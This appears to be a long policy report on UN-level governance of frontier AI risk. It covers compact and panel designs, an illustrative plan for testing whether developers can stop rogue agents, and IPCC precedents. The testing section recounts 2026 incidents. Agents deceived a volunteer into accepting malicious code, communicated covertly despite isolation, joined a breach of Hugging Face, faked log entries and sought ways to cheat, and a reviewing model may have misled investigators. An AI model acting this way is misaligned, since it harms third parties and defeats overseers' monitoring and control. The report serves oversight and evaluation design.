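The Centre for Future Generations, a European research group, also concentrated on methods. Its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* asked the Dialogue's co-chairs to commit to an intergovernmental expert group on common methods for auditing AI. It also proposed working tracks for separate themes, each with one product per session, and a permanent secretariat with technical expertise. Frontier developers would have to submit data on their systems' capabilities and autonomy, much as companies file financial reports.

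The group's main measure is the "autonomy gap", the difference between how much independence the law allows an AI system and how much it has in practice. The measure is relevant to loss of control, but CFG would apply it across human thinking, security and work. CFG did not ask for a workstream on catastrophic risk, but it did suggest linking the safety institutes' test protocols to UN reporting, since the institutes have testing capacity that the UN lacks. Linking the protocols is more realistic over the next few years than building a UN laboratory.

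### A compact limited to extreme risks

Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report by a Mumbai think tank, calls for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. The group launched the report in Geneva on 6 July, the day the Global Dialogue opened. According to the ICT4Peace Foundation, which co-hosted the launch, the compact would cover four dangers: AI-powered cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and irreversible loss of human control. Countries would keep their own laws but agree on definitions of these risks, minimum safeguards and ways of responding together.

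The report's discussion of cyberattacks includes the use of AI in nuclear command systems. This use falls outside the civilian mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue, so the compact would need a different host body or a narrower scope.

Sundeep Waslekar, the think tank's president, said countries could treat a model as high-risk if training it took more than about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations. He also proposed common standards for testing before release and a register of dangerous incidents. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would count as high-risk at the lower end of his range but not at the upper end.

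Any fixed threshold would also become outdated. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. Part of this drop comes from better algorithms, which need fewer operations, so after a few years a developer could build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold. Someone would have to keep reviewing the threshold, but the outline reported by the ICT4Peace Foundation names no body to do so or to order assessments.

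The leaders of the Red Cross federation, the Inter-Parliamentary Union and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons supported the report, as did representatives of African governments. Most of them can campaign for a compact but cannot sign one on behalf of a state.

The compact's supporters have two answers to great-power refusal. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, said at the launch that a shared perception of threat may be enough for even strategic rivals to cooperate. He called the compact "a rather light form of regulation" (Greminger (2026)). The report also suggests that countries in the Global South use their purchasing power, markets and minerals to bargain for better terms and keep dangerous models out. They would need reliable assessments of which models are dangerous before they had any bargaining power.

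Other designs would go much further. Under the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, a safety protocol could sort AI systems by risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and higher-risk ones would need a licence. Developers could build very high-risk systems only in a joint international laboratory, and could not build extremely risky ones until sufficient safeguards existed. Assigning a system to a tier would have legal consequences, so companies and governments would have much more reason to dispute the assessment than they would a UN report. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists several related proposals, including one for developers to pause together based on test results.

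### What governments have asked for

The call that Finland and Norway launched in September 2026 is the closest governments have come to asking for a new body on frontier risk. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, says the call asks UN members to build on existing efforts while exploring a new international institution. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a column in IPS Journal, describes the proposed institution as an international agency to oversee frontier AI. Exploring an institution commits a government to much less than accepting its oversight, and neither column mentions a power to order assessments.

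Support for the call has grown since September. Head Topics reports that 32 states and the European Commission had signed by the Bridgetown summit. Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore were among the first signatories, but India did not sign at the launch.

The proposals from Bridgetown focused more on capacity than on a standing group on catastrophic risk. Xinhua reports that participants wanted stronger institutions to manage AI risks, particularly in the Global South, and shared regional pools of processors. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) adds that a UN-supported network for building AI capacity already has 27 centres in five regions. These centres could help countries test how models behave in local languages, but few are likely to have the specialists and equipment needed to investigate loss of control.

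#### Would it crowd out present harms?

In the IPS Journal column, a former OECD chief of staff complains that the Security Council's September meeting left out AI's effects on jobs and inequality. Apart from member states' representatives, no women and nobody from the Global South or civil society spoke. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, also want AI safety to include social, political and economic effects.

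These critics do not necessarily oppose a frontier body. The former OECD official wanted the Council to consider the Finnish–Norwegian proposal, but objected to a discussion that covered little besides the technology and how to fix it.

Pouget and colleagues would answer that a separate report on frontier risk leaves the UN free to cover everything else. This is partly convincing, since the Panel could spend more time on neglected languages or child safety if another body handled frontier risk. But donors and ministers have limited money and attention, and a body that warns of mass deaths will usually get more of both than one that studies unfair hiring software. The arrangement would be fairer if the frontier work had its own funding rather than drawing on the voluntary contributions that support the Panel.

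#### Would it serve the companies?

The Indian Express column mentions the suspicion that AI companies support regulation because smaller rivals could not afford to comply with it. The columnist replies that the case for public oversight does not depend on the motives of chief executives. That is right about whether to have oversight, but motives matter a great deal in choosing the tests, because a company that helps to write a test may favour one its own model can pass. An assessment body could take evidence from developers without giving them a vote on the method.

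#### What if Washington and Beijing refuse?

A body that only reviews published research can work without the consent of the American or Chinese government, as the UN Panel does over American objections. Testing unreleased models would require the cooperation of the companies that build them, most of which are American or Chinese.

Ho and colleagues suggested rewarding participation in an international regime with access to advanced AI or computing power. This would be a weak incentive for the two countries that already have the most of both. They also raised possible import restrictions on AI from countries that do not meet agreed standards. These could put more pressure on companies, but the importing countries would lose access to the technology. CFG instead proposes using General Assembly resolutions, so that other countries can go ahead without the great powers. Ho and colleagues warned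 that a small group of like-minded states can decide more easily but may find it harder to bring in others later.

As a smaller first step, a few of the 32 states that signed the Finnish–Norwegian call could jointly pay for a larger trial of whether released models help novices with dangerous laboratory work. They would need no vote in the Assembly and no American signature. Britain commissioned the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change, by itself, and Pouget and colleagues cite it as an outside report that influenced the UN without any formal link. Governments elsewhere might, however, give less weight to a study they had no part in.

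### The designs compared

| Design | Who would order the work | Who would assess | Output | Role of governments | New tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI (2023) | An intergovernmental commission | Working groups made up mainly of scientists | Consensus assessments and research agendas | Seats in the main decision-making bodies | No; a separate AI Safety Project would do research |
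| Carnegie–Oxford fast report (2024) | A permanent host outside the UN | Independent academics | Report at least once a year on advanced AI | Limited, such as endorsing the questions | No |
| Working group on capabilities and risks (2025) | The group's chair, after requests from states or the expert committee | 15 to 20 experts, at most three with industry ties | A report, a six-month update and ad hoc reports | Council of 40 states can amend the Panel's annual report or add footnotes | No |
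| Frontier AI Evaluation Framework (2026) | Member states, through the Global Dialogue | UN Panel and national regulators would develop the methods | Common testing framework | Negotiate the text | Sets methods, with no stated budget for tests |
| Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks (2026) | Not named in the launch outline | Not named in the launch outline | Shared definitions, safeguards and an incident register | Agree on the compact and apply it at home | Tests before release, under common standards |

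## How a commissioned technical assessment would be carried out

Most of the designs proposed since 2023 do not include running a test. This section illustrates what running one would take, using an invented case in which the General Assembly commissions and funds an assessment of whether developers can reliably stop a current AI agent that acts outside its instructions. The test results are also invented, but the incidents, the testing bodies and the terms of access are real.

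### Framing the question

The Assembly would need to turn its worry into a question that a test can answer. "Developers" could mean three companies or thirty, and "current" needs a date and a list of model versions. "Stop" could mean only ending the agent's program, or also closing the accounts it has opened and removing what it has left on other people's computers.

The hardest phrase in the question is "outside its instructions". In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on a cybersecurity challenge, and some of them acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI had not told the agents to avoid such behaviour, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed to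 be told. An assessment that counted only broken instructions would miss this case, so the question should cover any action that the operator did not ask for and would not have allowed.

In the same incident, AISI's staff ended all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. A workable question about how often a developer "stops" a rogue agent therefore needs two parts: how often the developer notices the agent within a set time, and how often it then halts the agent within a set time.

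The company under study may also decide the scope. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), working for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, studied the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had agreed with OpenAI to cover seven questions, one of them at the company's request, and to leave out everything else, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. They could therefore describe the agents' actions in great detail but could not assess whether the company could have stopped them sooner.

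According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's testing institute advises evaluators to settle first which decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step. The Assembly could publish its answers on both points before testing began, along with the final question, the models, the time limits and any exclusions, so that nobody could quietly change the question to suit the results.

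### Choosing the assessors

The commission would next need a team and a declaration of interests from each team member. The obvious place to look is the network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They adopted this name after talks in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator, according to the British press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

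The network's members have much of the necessary skill, but they work for governments. The US standards agency NIST (2026) wrote that its AI testing centre, CAISI, would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. CAISI should declare that interest when American companies are being tested, though there is nothing improper about it. A team drawn only from the network's members would also have trouble convincing Beijing, because China has no institute in the network.

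Private assessors have a different conflict of interest. METR takes no payment from companies for this kind of assessment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 during the investigation. Its need for access matters more than the money. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. A disclosure form covering only shares and consulting fees would not have revealed this conflict.

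The commission could reduce this pressure by negotiating access itself, on the same terms for any team it appoints. It should also avoid screening so strictly that nobody competent is left. AISI's staff know from experience how a rogue agent goes unnoticed, so they would be valuable test designers, but someone else should probably judge whether a developer did better than AISI did.

### Getting access

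The assessors would bring a list of what they need to see to answer the question. The claims they could support would depend on the kind of access they had.

| Access | Claims it can support | Claims it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether a released agent stops when a customer tells it to | How an unreleased agent behaves, or how quickly the company's staff would react |
| Unreleased model | What the agent does without its usual filters, and whether it resists a stop command | Whether the company would notice |
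| Internal logs | What agents did in past incidents, when staff noticed and how long they took to act | How often the same thing would happen under other conditions |
| Interviews with staff | Who may shut an agent down, and how the procedure works in practice | Success rates, or problems that staff do not know about or will not discuss |

#### Public interfaces and unreleased models

Public interfaces are the easiest form of access to get, since anyone with an account can test them, but they are the least useful for a commissioned assessment. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that filters on a released product can hide what the model can do, and that usage limits may keep a test too small to be informative. The model that needs assessing also may not be public. According to OpenAI's *Hugging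 Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model behind the breach was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

Assessors can be given several levels of access to an unreleased model. With black-box access, they send requests and read the replies, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and lets them train the model further on their own data. White-box access covers all the model's internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces false negatives, in which assessors miss a dangerous ability the model has. Deeper access also makes it easier for assessors to work out a company's trade secrets.

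For a question about stopping agents, white-box access would mainly help assessors check whether an agent suspects it is being tested. The answer depends mostly on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which access to the model cannot reveal.

METR's investigators had neither kind of access to the prototype. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could only read what the model had done, not test whether it would do it again.

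#### Logs and interviews

The investigators did get records, but their experience shows that much depends on who selects the records. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted the gaps, the company provided a broader set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first. To check how complete the records were, the investigators took 100 random messages that agents had sent one another and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board.

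Even a nearly complete set of logs can be unreliable. Agents had faked entries in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, though these were all small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators found no case of an agent successfully deleting its own records, but they could not rule it out.

The transcripts also lacked the times of individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. They could check their method against exact times for 20 actions. The reconstructed times were good enough to describe the course of the attack, but an assessment of how fast a developer can stop an agent would depend on precise times. The commission would have to tell companies months in advance which records to keep.

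Interviews can show assessors where to look. Several of the nine OpenAI researchers who spoke to METR's team said the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026. The logs from July could not have shown this, and assessors would need to find the records from May to confirm it.

#### Who grants access, and on what terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) states that outside access to frontier systems still depends on the developer's discretion. The cases from 2026 support this, though the terms of access vary widely.

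Anthropic and OpenAI let AISI switch off some of their models' safety filters because it is a "trusted testing partner". AISI published its own account of what went wrong afterwards, naming both companies' models. It also published a technical report, which is 35 pages long according to Out-Law.

After the breach, OpenAI invited a team from METR to investigate. They reached an agreement on 29 July, and the investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for more data and often got it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, except for their description of the scope and terms of the work. The UN Panel had far less access for its brief on the same incident.

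In the United States, CAISI made agreements to evaluate models before release, with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. An executive order in June set up a separate voluntary scheme, in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not mention testing and gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consultative role. The Treasury and two security agencies lead the scheme, and the process for deciding which models it covers is classified. It is unclear whether the scheme will connect to CAISI's work, let alone produce findings that other countries could read.

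The developers' newest promise is to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could watch how staff respond to a real alert, which an investigator who arrives two weeks later cannot do. But the pledges are voluntary, so a company can choose the evaluator, restrict what they see or end the arrangement unless a contract or law prevents it.

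Access also includes enough time to test the model. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of two Anthropic models in 2025 had about a week. That is enough time to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat a test that failed.

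#### Refusals and leaks

If a company refused access, the assessors could publish the refusal in place of that company's result, so that readers would at least know about it. They should not guess at the result, since the company may have an honest reason for refusing.

The assessors might also leak what they learn. In May 2026, hackers probed METR's systems, possibly looking for access to frontier models (METR, 2026). Around the same time, METR accidentally left some sensitive model outputs where an attacker could in principle have reached them. It believes nobody did, and has since hired a head of security. Charnock and colleagues suggest protections that auditors use in other industries, such as temporary accounts, reading rooms on the company's premises and a record of every file an assessor opens. Assessors can also work through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers.

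### Running the tests

The core test for this question could be a drill. Without warning the staff on duty, the assessors would have an agent do something harmless but forbidden, such as copying a marked file to a dummy server. For each drill, they would record in a table when the agent acted, when someone noticed, when the agent stopped, and whether any copy of the agent was still running.

The first danger is that a test of rogue agents could itself produce a rogue agent. AISI had deliberately given its agents open internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had not monitored the evaluation as it ran. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. The drills would therefore need live monitoring and a sealed network with imitation websites. The imitation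 network would make the drills less realistic, and a capable agent may notice the difference.

A badly built task can also cause the behaviour the assessors are trying to measure. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its remit. Many of the OpenAI agents that looked for ways to cheat also had tasks that were accidentally impossible. The assessors should check beforehand that every task has a legitimate solution.

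AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of about one in five. This does not measure the model's general rate of misbehaviour, because the conditions were unusually permissive and the runs were not independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

Finally, the commissioned team would have to review the results. METR's team had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the incident. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. A commissioned team could use a model from another developer and have people read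 a random sample of the transcripts in full.

### Stating likelihood and confidence

Suppose the assessors run 200 drills at one company. Its monitoring raises an alert in 160 of them, and in 156 of those the staff halt the agent within the time limit. The company therefore stops the agent in 78 per cent of all drills (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 72 to 83 per cent), but it could truthfully announce that it stops 97.5 per cent of the rogue agents it detects. The public needs the 78 per cent figure, and the company needs both to see that its problem is detection.

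A perfect score would not rule out failures of control. When a test produces no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit for the true failure rate. For 200 separate drills, the limit is 1.5 per cent, which could still mean many failures at a company that runs millions of agents.

These figures describe likelihood, or how often something happens. Confidence is a judgement about how well the evidence supports a figure. The assessors might have high confidence that the company stops about four in five agents in drills of this kind, but low confidence that it would do as well against an agent that hides what it is doing. If the summary leaves out the low-confidence judgement, ministers will probably take 78 per cent as the chance of keeping control in any emergency.

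Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from drills is much harder. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain that the methods engineers use for nuclear plants and aircraft assume that people can list in advance how a system might fail. General-purpose AI does not fit that assumption well, and there is no agreement on the best method. One approach they describe, which would suit this case, gives a broad band of risk instead of a single probability, with every assumption written down. The assessors could also ask experts for estimates, but the result would depend partly on how those estimates were combined.

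### Outside review

Reviewers would need the data and the analysis as well as the draft report, because a spreadsheet error may not be visible in the report's text. They would send written objections, and the assessors would have to answer each one. Ideally the reviewers would also rerun part of the analysis.

The cases from 2026 fall short of this. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate the key findings of its own report. METR's investigators did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims. AISI said it intended to have METR independently review its July incident, but the two had not yet settled the scope. METR has the skills for such a review, but it and AISI belong to a small group of testers who all need the developers' goodwill. Adding someone who investigates air crashes or hospital deaths would give the review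 a member who does not need that goodwill.

The developer should also see the draft, since it will notice factual mistakes that nobody else can. But OpenAI's comments on the METR report went beyond factual errors and confidential information, and the investigators adjusted emphasis and tone in response. The commission could limit the developer to correcting errors and flagging security risks, and let it state any disagreement with the conclusions in a signed annex.

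### Splitting the report in two

A full account of how an agent went unnoticed would also be a guide for the next attacker. Canada's testing institute, in a paper that AISI summarised, argues for as much openness as possible, combined with "selective disclosure" of dangerous details. The assessors could divide their findings like this:

| Subject | Public report | Restricted report |
|---|---|---|
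| Results | Share of drills in which each company stopped the agent, with confidence | Results for each monitoring tool |
| Weaknesses | Number, seriousness and whether the company has fixed them | What they are and how to reproduce them |
| Evidence | Kinds of records, their quantity and any gaps | Logs, transcripts and interview notes |
| Redactions | Number, reasons and effect on the conclusions | Full text |

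The public version could omit how a safeguard failed, but not the fact that it failed or how often. It could include more of the detail once the company had fixed the weakness.

METR's report came close to this arrangement. The investigators gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public report and had the investigators paraphrase others. The investigators state at the top of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This assurance is useful, but it comes from the same people who had to negotiate the redactions. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors read the unredacted material and confirm that the cuts are reasonable. It would be better still to use a reviewer who took no part in the negotiations and could overrule the company when it redacts material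 that is merely embarrassing.

Deciding who gets the restricted report is hard. The company needs it to fix the problem, and its home government will expect it. If nobody else sees it, other countries have to take the public version on trust, but every extra reader makes a leak more likely. A small group of cleared experts from all five UN regions could read it on the Assembly's behalf. Weapons inspectors have long had to balance trust and secrecy in the same way under their treaties.

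### The government response

The two reports would go to governments. The Assembly cannot force a state to change its laws, but states that voted to commission the assessment could promise in the same resolution to reply in writing within, say, six months. Each state would list the findings it accepts, what it will do and by when, and its reasons for rejecting any others.

After its own incident, AISI said it would tighten controls on internet access, monitor evaluations as they run and check that its tasks are solvable. This is a fair model because an outsider can find out a year later whether it did. In the illustration, a government that hosts a developer might require companies to keep time-stamped logs, and one that only buys AI might ask for drill results before signing a contract.

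The most likely failure is that a government acknowledges the report but promises no action. A standard reply form with a separate box for each finding would make this more awkward. The form would not help with a government that had voted against commissioning the report and never promised to reply, and that government might host most of the AI companies.

### Taking part from a country without a frontier developer

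Kenya is the network's only African member, and its record shows how limited a member's role can be without the means to run tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces each member's role in the network's three published joint exercises, from a pilot in November 2024 to a test of agents in July 2025. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. In the second exercise, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform, and Kenyan staff assessed the answers in Kiswahili. In the third, Kenyan staff designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institute ran them and scored the results with its own tools. Both reports list Kenyan staff as co-authors, but there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises.

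Money is only part of the explanation, because Canada has no documented runs either. The records do not show whether the two countries chose these roles.

The division of labour may affect the results as well as who gets credit. In the exercise on agents, the automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best placed to spot scoring errors in Kiswahili had little control over the scoring tool. In the illustrative drills, a monitor that works well in English could miss an agent working in Kiswahili, and a team without Kiswahili speakers might never think to check.

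Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work, choose its own methods of analysis and have the right to publish. They also call for multi-year funding and dedicated computing power. Kenya's institute already has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing power.

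Assessing frontier developers would add further requirements. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, which OpenAI provided free. An assessor from Nairobi would need a similar allowance that the company could not withdraw, and either systems secure enough to hold confidential material or a place to read it. They would also need permission to enter the country. METR's investigators began work at OpenAI on the evening of the day they reached agreement, which is hardly possible for someone who has to apply for a visa. Some models already carry government restrictions on access, and a foreign assessor would need an exemption in advance.

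Even if the commission paid for all this, Kenya's role could still be limited to checking translations. Kenya's institute could take part on equal terms by leading the drills on agents working in African languages. It would choose which actions to forbid, run the agents itself and publish its results even if the other teams disagreed with them.

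## Precedents in international scientific bodies

Governments have asked international groups of scientists to assess shared dangers since at least 1955, when the UN General Assembly set up a committee on atomic radiation. They later created similar bodies for the ozone layer, climate change and biodiversity. The founders of each body had to decide who picks the experts, how to divide the seats among regions and who approves the final text, and they reached quite different answers.

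The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the best known of the four and helped inspire the Safety Report. Its public record is unusually detailed and includes its failures.

### How the climate panel chooses its authors

The IPCC has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Its authors are volunteers who review published studies. In each cycle they write three long reports, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to cut emissions, followed by a synthesis.

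Candidates usually go first to a national contact point, often the environment ministry or the weather service, which sends some of the names to the IPCC (Tandon, 2025, *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*). Observer organisations can also nominate people. The Bureau, 34 office-holders elected by governments, then makes the final choice. For the current, seventh assessment, the IPCC (2025) appointed 664 people from 3,771 nominees.

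That is fewer than six nominees for each place, compared with about 65 applicants for each seat on the UN Panel. The comparison slightly overstates the IPCC candidates' chances, because national officials had already screened many of them. Governments can use this screening to influence selection. A ministry can leave a scientist off its list because it dislikes their views, and the scientist then needs a nomination from an observer organisation.

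Of the IPCC's authors, 51 per cent come from developing countries or countries moving to a market economy, up from 44 per cent in the sixth assessment. The IPCC's *Progress Reports Gender Action Team* (2026) puts the regional shares at 29 per cent for Europe, 18 for Asia, 16 for North America, Central America and the Caribbean, 16 for Africa, 11 for the South-West Pacific and 10 for South America. Africa's share of authors is well below its 28 per cent share of UN member states. The IPCC's regions also differ from the five UN regional groups. One combines the United States and Canada with Haiti and Jamaica, so a high figure for that region need not include anyone from the Caribbean.

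Tandon found that half of the authors are citizens of countries in the Global South, but only 42 per cent work at institutions there, which is still a record. British institutions have the most authors, 59, and 28 of them are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Saudi institutions have 13 authors, of whom five are Saudi citizens and one works for the state oil company. Scientists told Carbon Brief, the climate news site that published the analysis, that people from the Global South often find it easier to apply through a northern institution.

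Nationality and country of employment are both valid measures of regional balance. A Kenyan at a British university may know Kenya well, but she depends on a British employer and probably has better computers than her colleagues in Nairobi. An AI body that reports only its members' nationalities would hide this difference. The difference may be larger in AI than in climate science because a few companies own so much of the equipment.

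#### Who holds the lead roles

Some IPCC authors have more influence than others. As Carbon Brief explains, coordinating lead authors manage a whole chapter and lead authors write sections of it. Review editors make sure the writers deal properly with comments. The IPCC's regional figures combine the three roles, so they do not show whether developing countries also hold half of the coordinating posts.

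A post may be worth less to someone who has no staff. ICTP, a research centre in Trieste, helped run a programme that chose 57 early-career scientists to support coordinating lead authors from developing countries, and that pays for the scientists' stipends, equipment and travel. More than 5,000 people applied, so what was lacking was evidently money, not willing scientists.

Nearly two-thirds of the IPCC's Bureau came from developing countries in 2024, according to the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, in African Arguments' *We're not quite there yet* (2024). He named a different problem as a priority, which was that a small number of countries can dominate within each region. Each of the three working groups has one co-chair from Asia and one from Europe or North America, so none of the six is from Africa or Latin America, though the IPCC's three vice-chairs include one from Tanzania and one from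 Cuba.

### Approving a summary line by line

Governments "accept" the chapters, which can run to more than a thousand pages, as a whole without negotiating the wording. Ministers and journalists read the summary for policymakers, which is about 30 pages long. Delegates go through the summary line by line with authors in the room, and a sentence passes only if no government objects. The authors can resist a change that contradicts the chapters, so a delegate who dislikes a finding has a better chance of softening or removing it than of reversing it.

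In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries spent six days in Berlin on the IPCC's report about cutting emissions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The draft summary sorted countries into four income groups and graphed each group's emissions. Leaked drafts attributed most of the recent rise in emissions to growing populations and economies in the developing world, above all in China.

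Developing countries objected to the graphs. According to newspaper reports cited by The Third Pole, they feared that industrialised countries, which they hold historically responsible for climate change, would use the graphs to reopen the question of who should bear the burden. Global Issues' *IPCC Climate Report Calls for “Major Institutional Change”* (2014) reported that some rich countries wanted finer categories than "developed" and "developing", presumably because these would put more of the burden on countries like China. Delegates had already argued about income groups in March, over the summary on impacts, according to Third World Network.

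The governments cut the income groups and the graphs from the summary. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, compared the leaked draft with the final text and found that the full report still contained the cut material. Third World Network recorded that many developing countries registered reservations about even the full report before they accepted its chapters.

The reported objection was to how negotiators would use the graphs, not to the accuracy of the numbers. Nobody added a false statement to the summary, but a minister who read only the summary would have missed where emissions were growing fastest, a year before governments were due to adopt a new climate agreement. The choice of authors is hard to blame, since the authors had included the material and the approval rule let governments remove it.

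The same two-part structure limits the damage, because anyone can compare the summary with the chapters and see what is missing. If governments ever demand a vote on the UN Panel's wording, publishing the experts' full text would be the most important protection to copy.

Line-by-line approval also favours countries that can send large delegations. Any government can block a sentence, but only if it has a delegate present to notice it. Delegates often move hard questions into smaller groups, and a single delegate can't attend two at once. The IPCC counted 115 participants from Europe and 39 from Africa at its October 2025 session in Lima.

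Pouget and colleagues credit the IPCC's approval process with getting its findings into national and international policy. They also mention the accusation that the IPCC makes its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. They consider this danger greatest where scientists have to assign likelihoods to future scenarios, which is most of what a report on catastrophic AI risk would do.

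If a draft summary on AI risk included a graph of serious incidents grouped by the developer's home country, the United States and China would have the same reason to remove it that developing countries had in Berlin.

An AI body could adopt the IPCC's language for uncertainty without adopting its political structure. IPCC authors use fixed terms: "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) draws on this practice in proposing that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, organise such a consensus. The paper notes that IPCC authors reach agreement by argument rather than voting, and describe alternative views where they cannot agree. NeurIPS could bring in far more researchers than a panel of 40, but it depends on industry funding, as the paper acknowledges, and no government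 has promised to listen to it.

### Six meetings without a timetable

The IPCC's member governments also decide its schedule and budget by consensus. A full assessment cycle takes five to seven years. The current one began in July 2023, and the IPCC planned to finish it in late 2029. Drafting is under way, but governments have failed at six meetings in a row to agree on when the three main reports should come out.

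IPCC delegates disagree about whether all three reports should be ready for the global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's formal review of progress, which ends in late 2028. When they met in Addis Ababa in October 2026, they had four schedules to choose from. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that the last report would appear in September 2028 on the fastest schedule and in July 2029 on the slowest. The delegates could not agree, and Skea suspended the meeting. The suspension also left the IPCC without a budget for the rest of the cycle and in what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) called a "serious funding crisis".

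According to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026), many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want the reports by 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time, to protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviewing drafts and let more countries take part. These concerns have some basis, since the reports' authors were appointed only in August 2025 and poorer countries have fewer people to review thousands of pages. Saudi Arabia and Russia are also major oil exporters, and a stocktake without the report on cutting emissions would suit them.

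Kenya is on the other side of this dispute from the least developed countries, most of which are also in Africa, so the dispute is not between rich and poor countries. A regional quota can guarantee Africa a number of seats, but it does not show what the people in them will want.

On 4 December 2026, governments agreed on the IPCC's 2027 budget but postponed talks on the timetable for its seventh assessment report (AR7) until a March meeting in Singapore, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC presented this as a success. Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science working group, called the announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", and said that work would continue under very difficult conditions.

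President Trump had already ordered his government to stop taking part in the IPCC and the biodiversity platform IPBES, in a memorandum of 7 January published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). Dialogue Earth reported that individual American scientists can still contribute, and in March an American, Kate Calvin, was still co-chair of the IPCC working group on cutting emissions. But the US government gave up its power to block a line of text. Skea said that the remaining governments would keep deciding by consensus, so a country that leaves such a body loses influence over the text but does not stop the others from agreeing on it.

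### Equal regional seats on biodiversity

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in 2012 and modelled much of it on the IPCC, but they made regional balance a firmer requirement. Its Multidisciplinary Expert Panel has 25 members, five from each of the five UN regional groups. Governments nominate and elect the members, who serve for their own expertise and do not speak for their region.

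Equal shares favour regions with fewer states. Eastern Europe gets as many seats as Africa, which has more than twice as many states. But unlike the IPCC's percentages, equal shares guarantee that every region is represented when the experts decide how to run an assessment.

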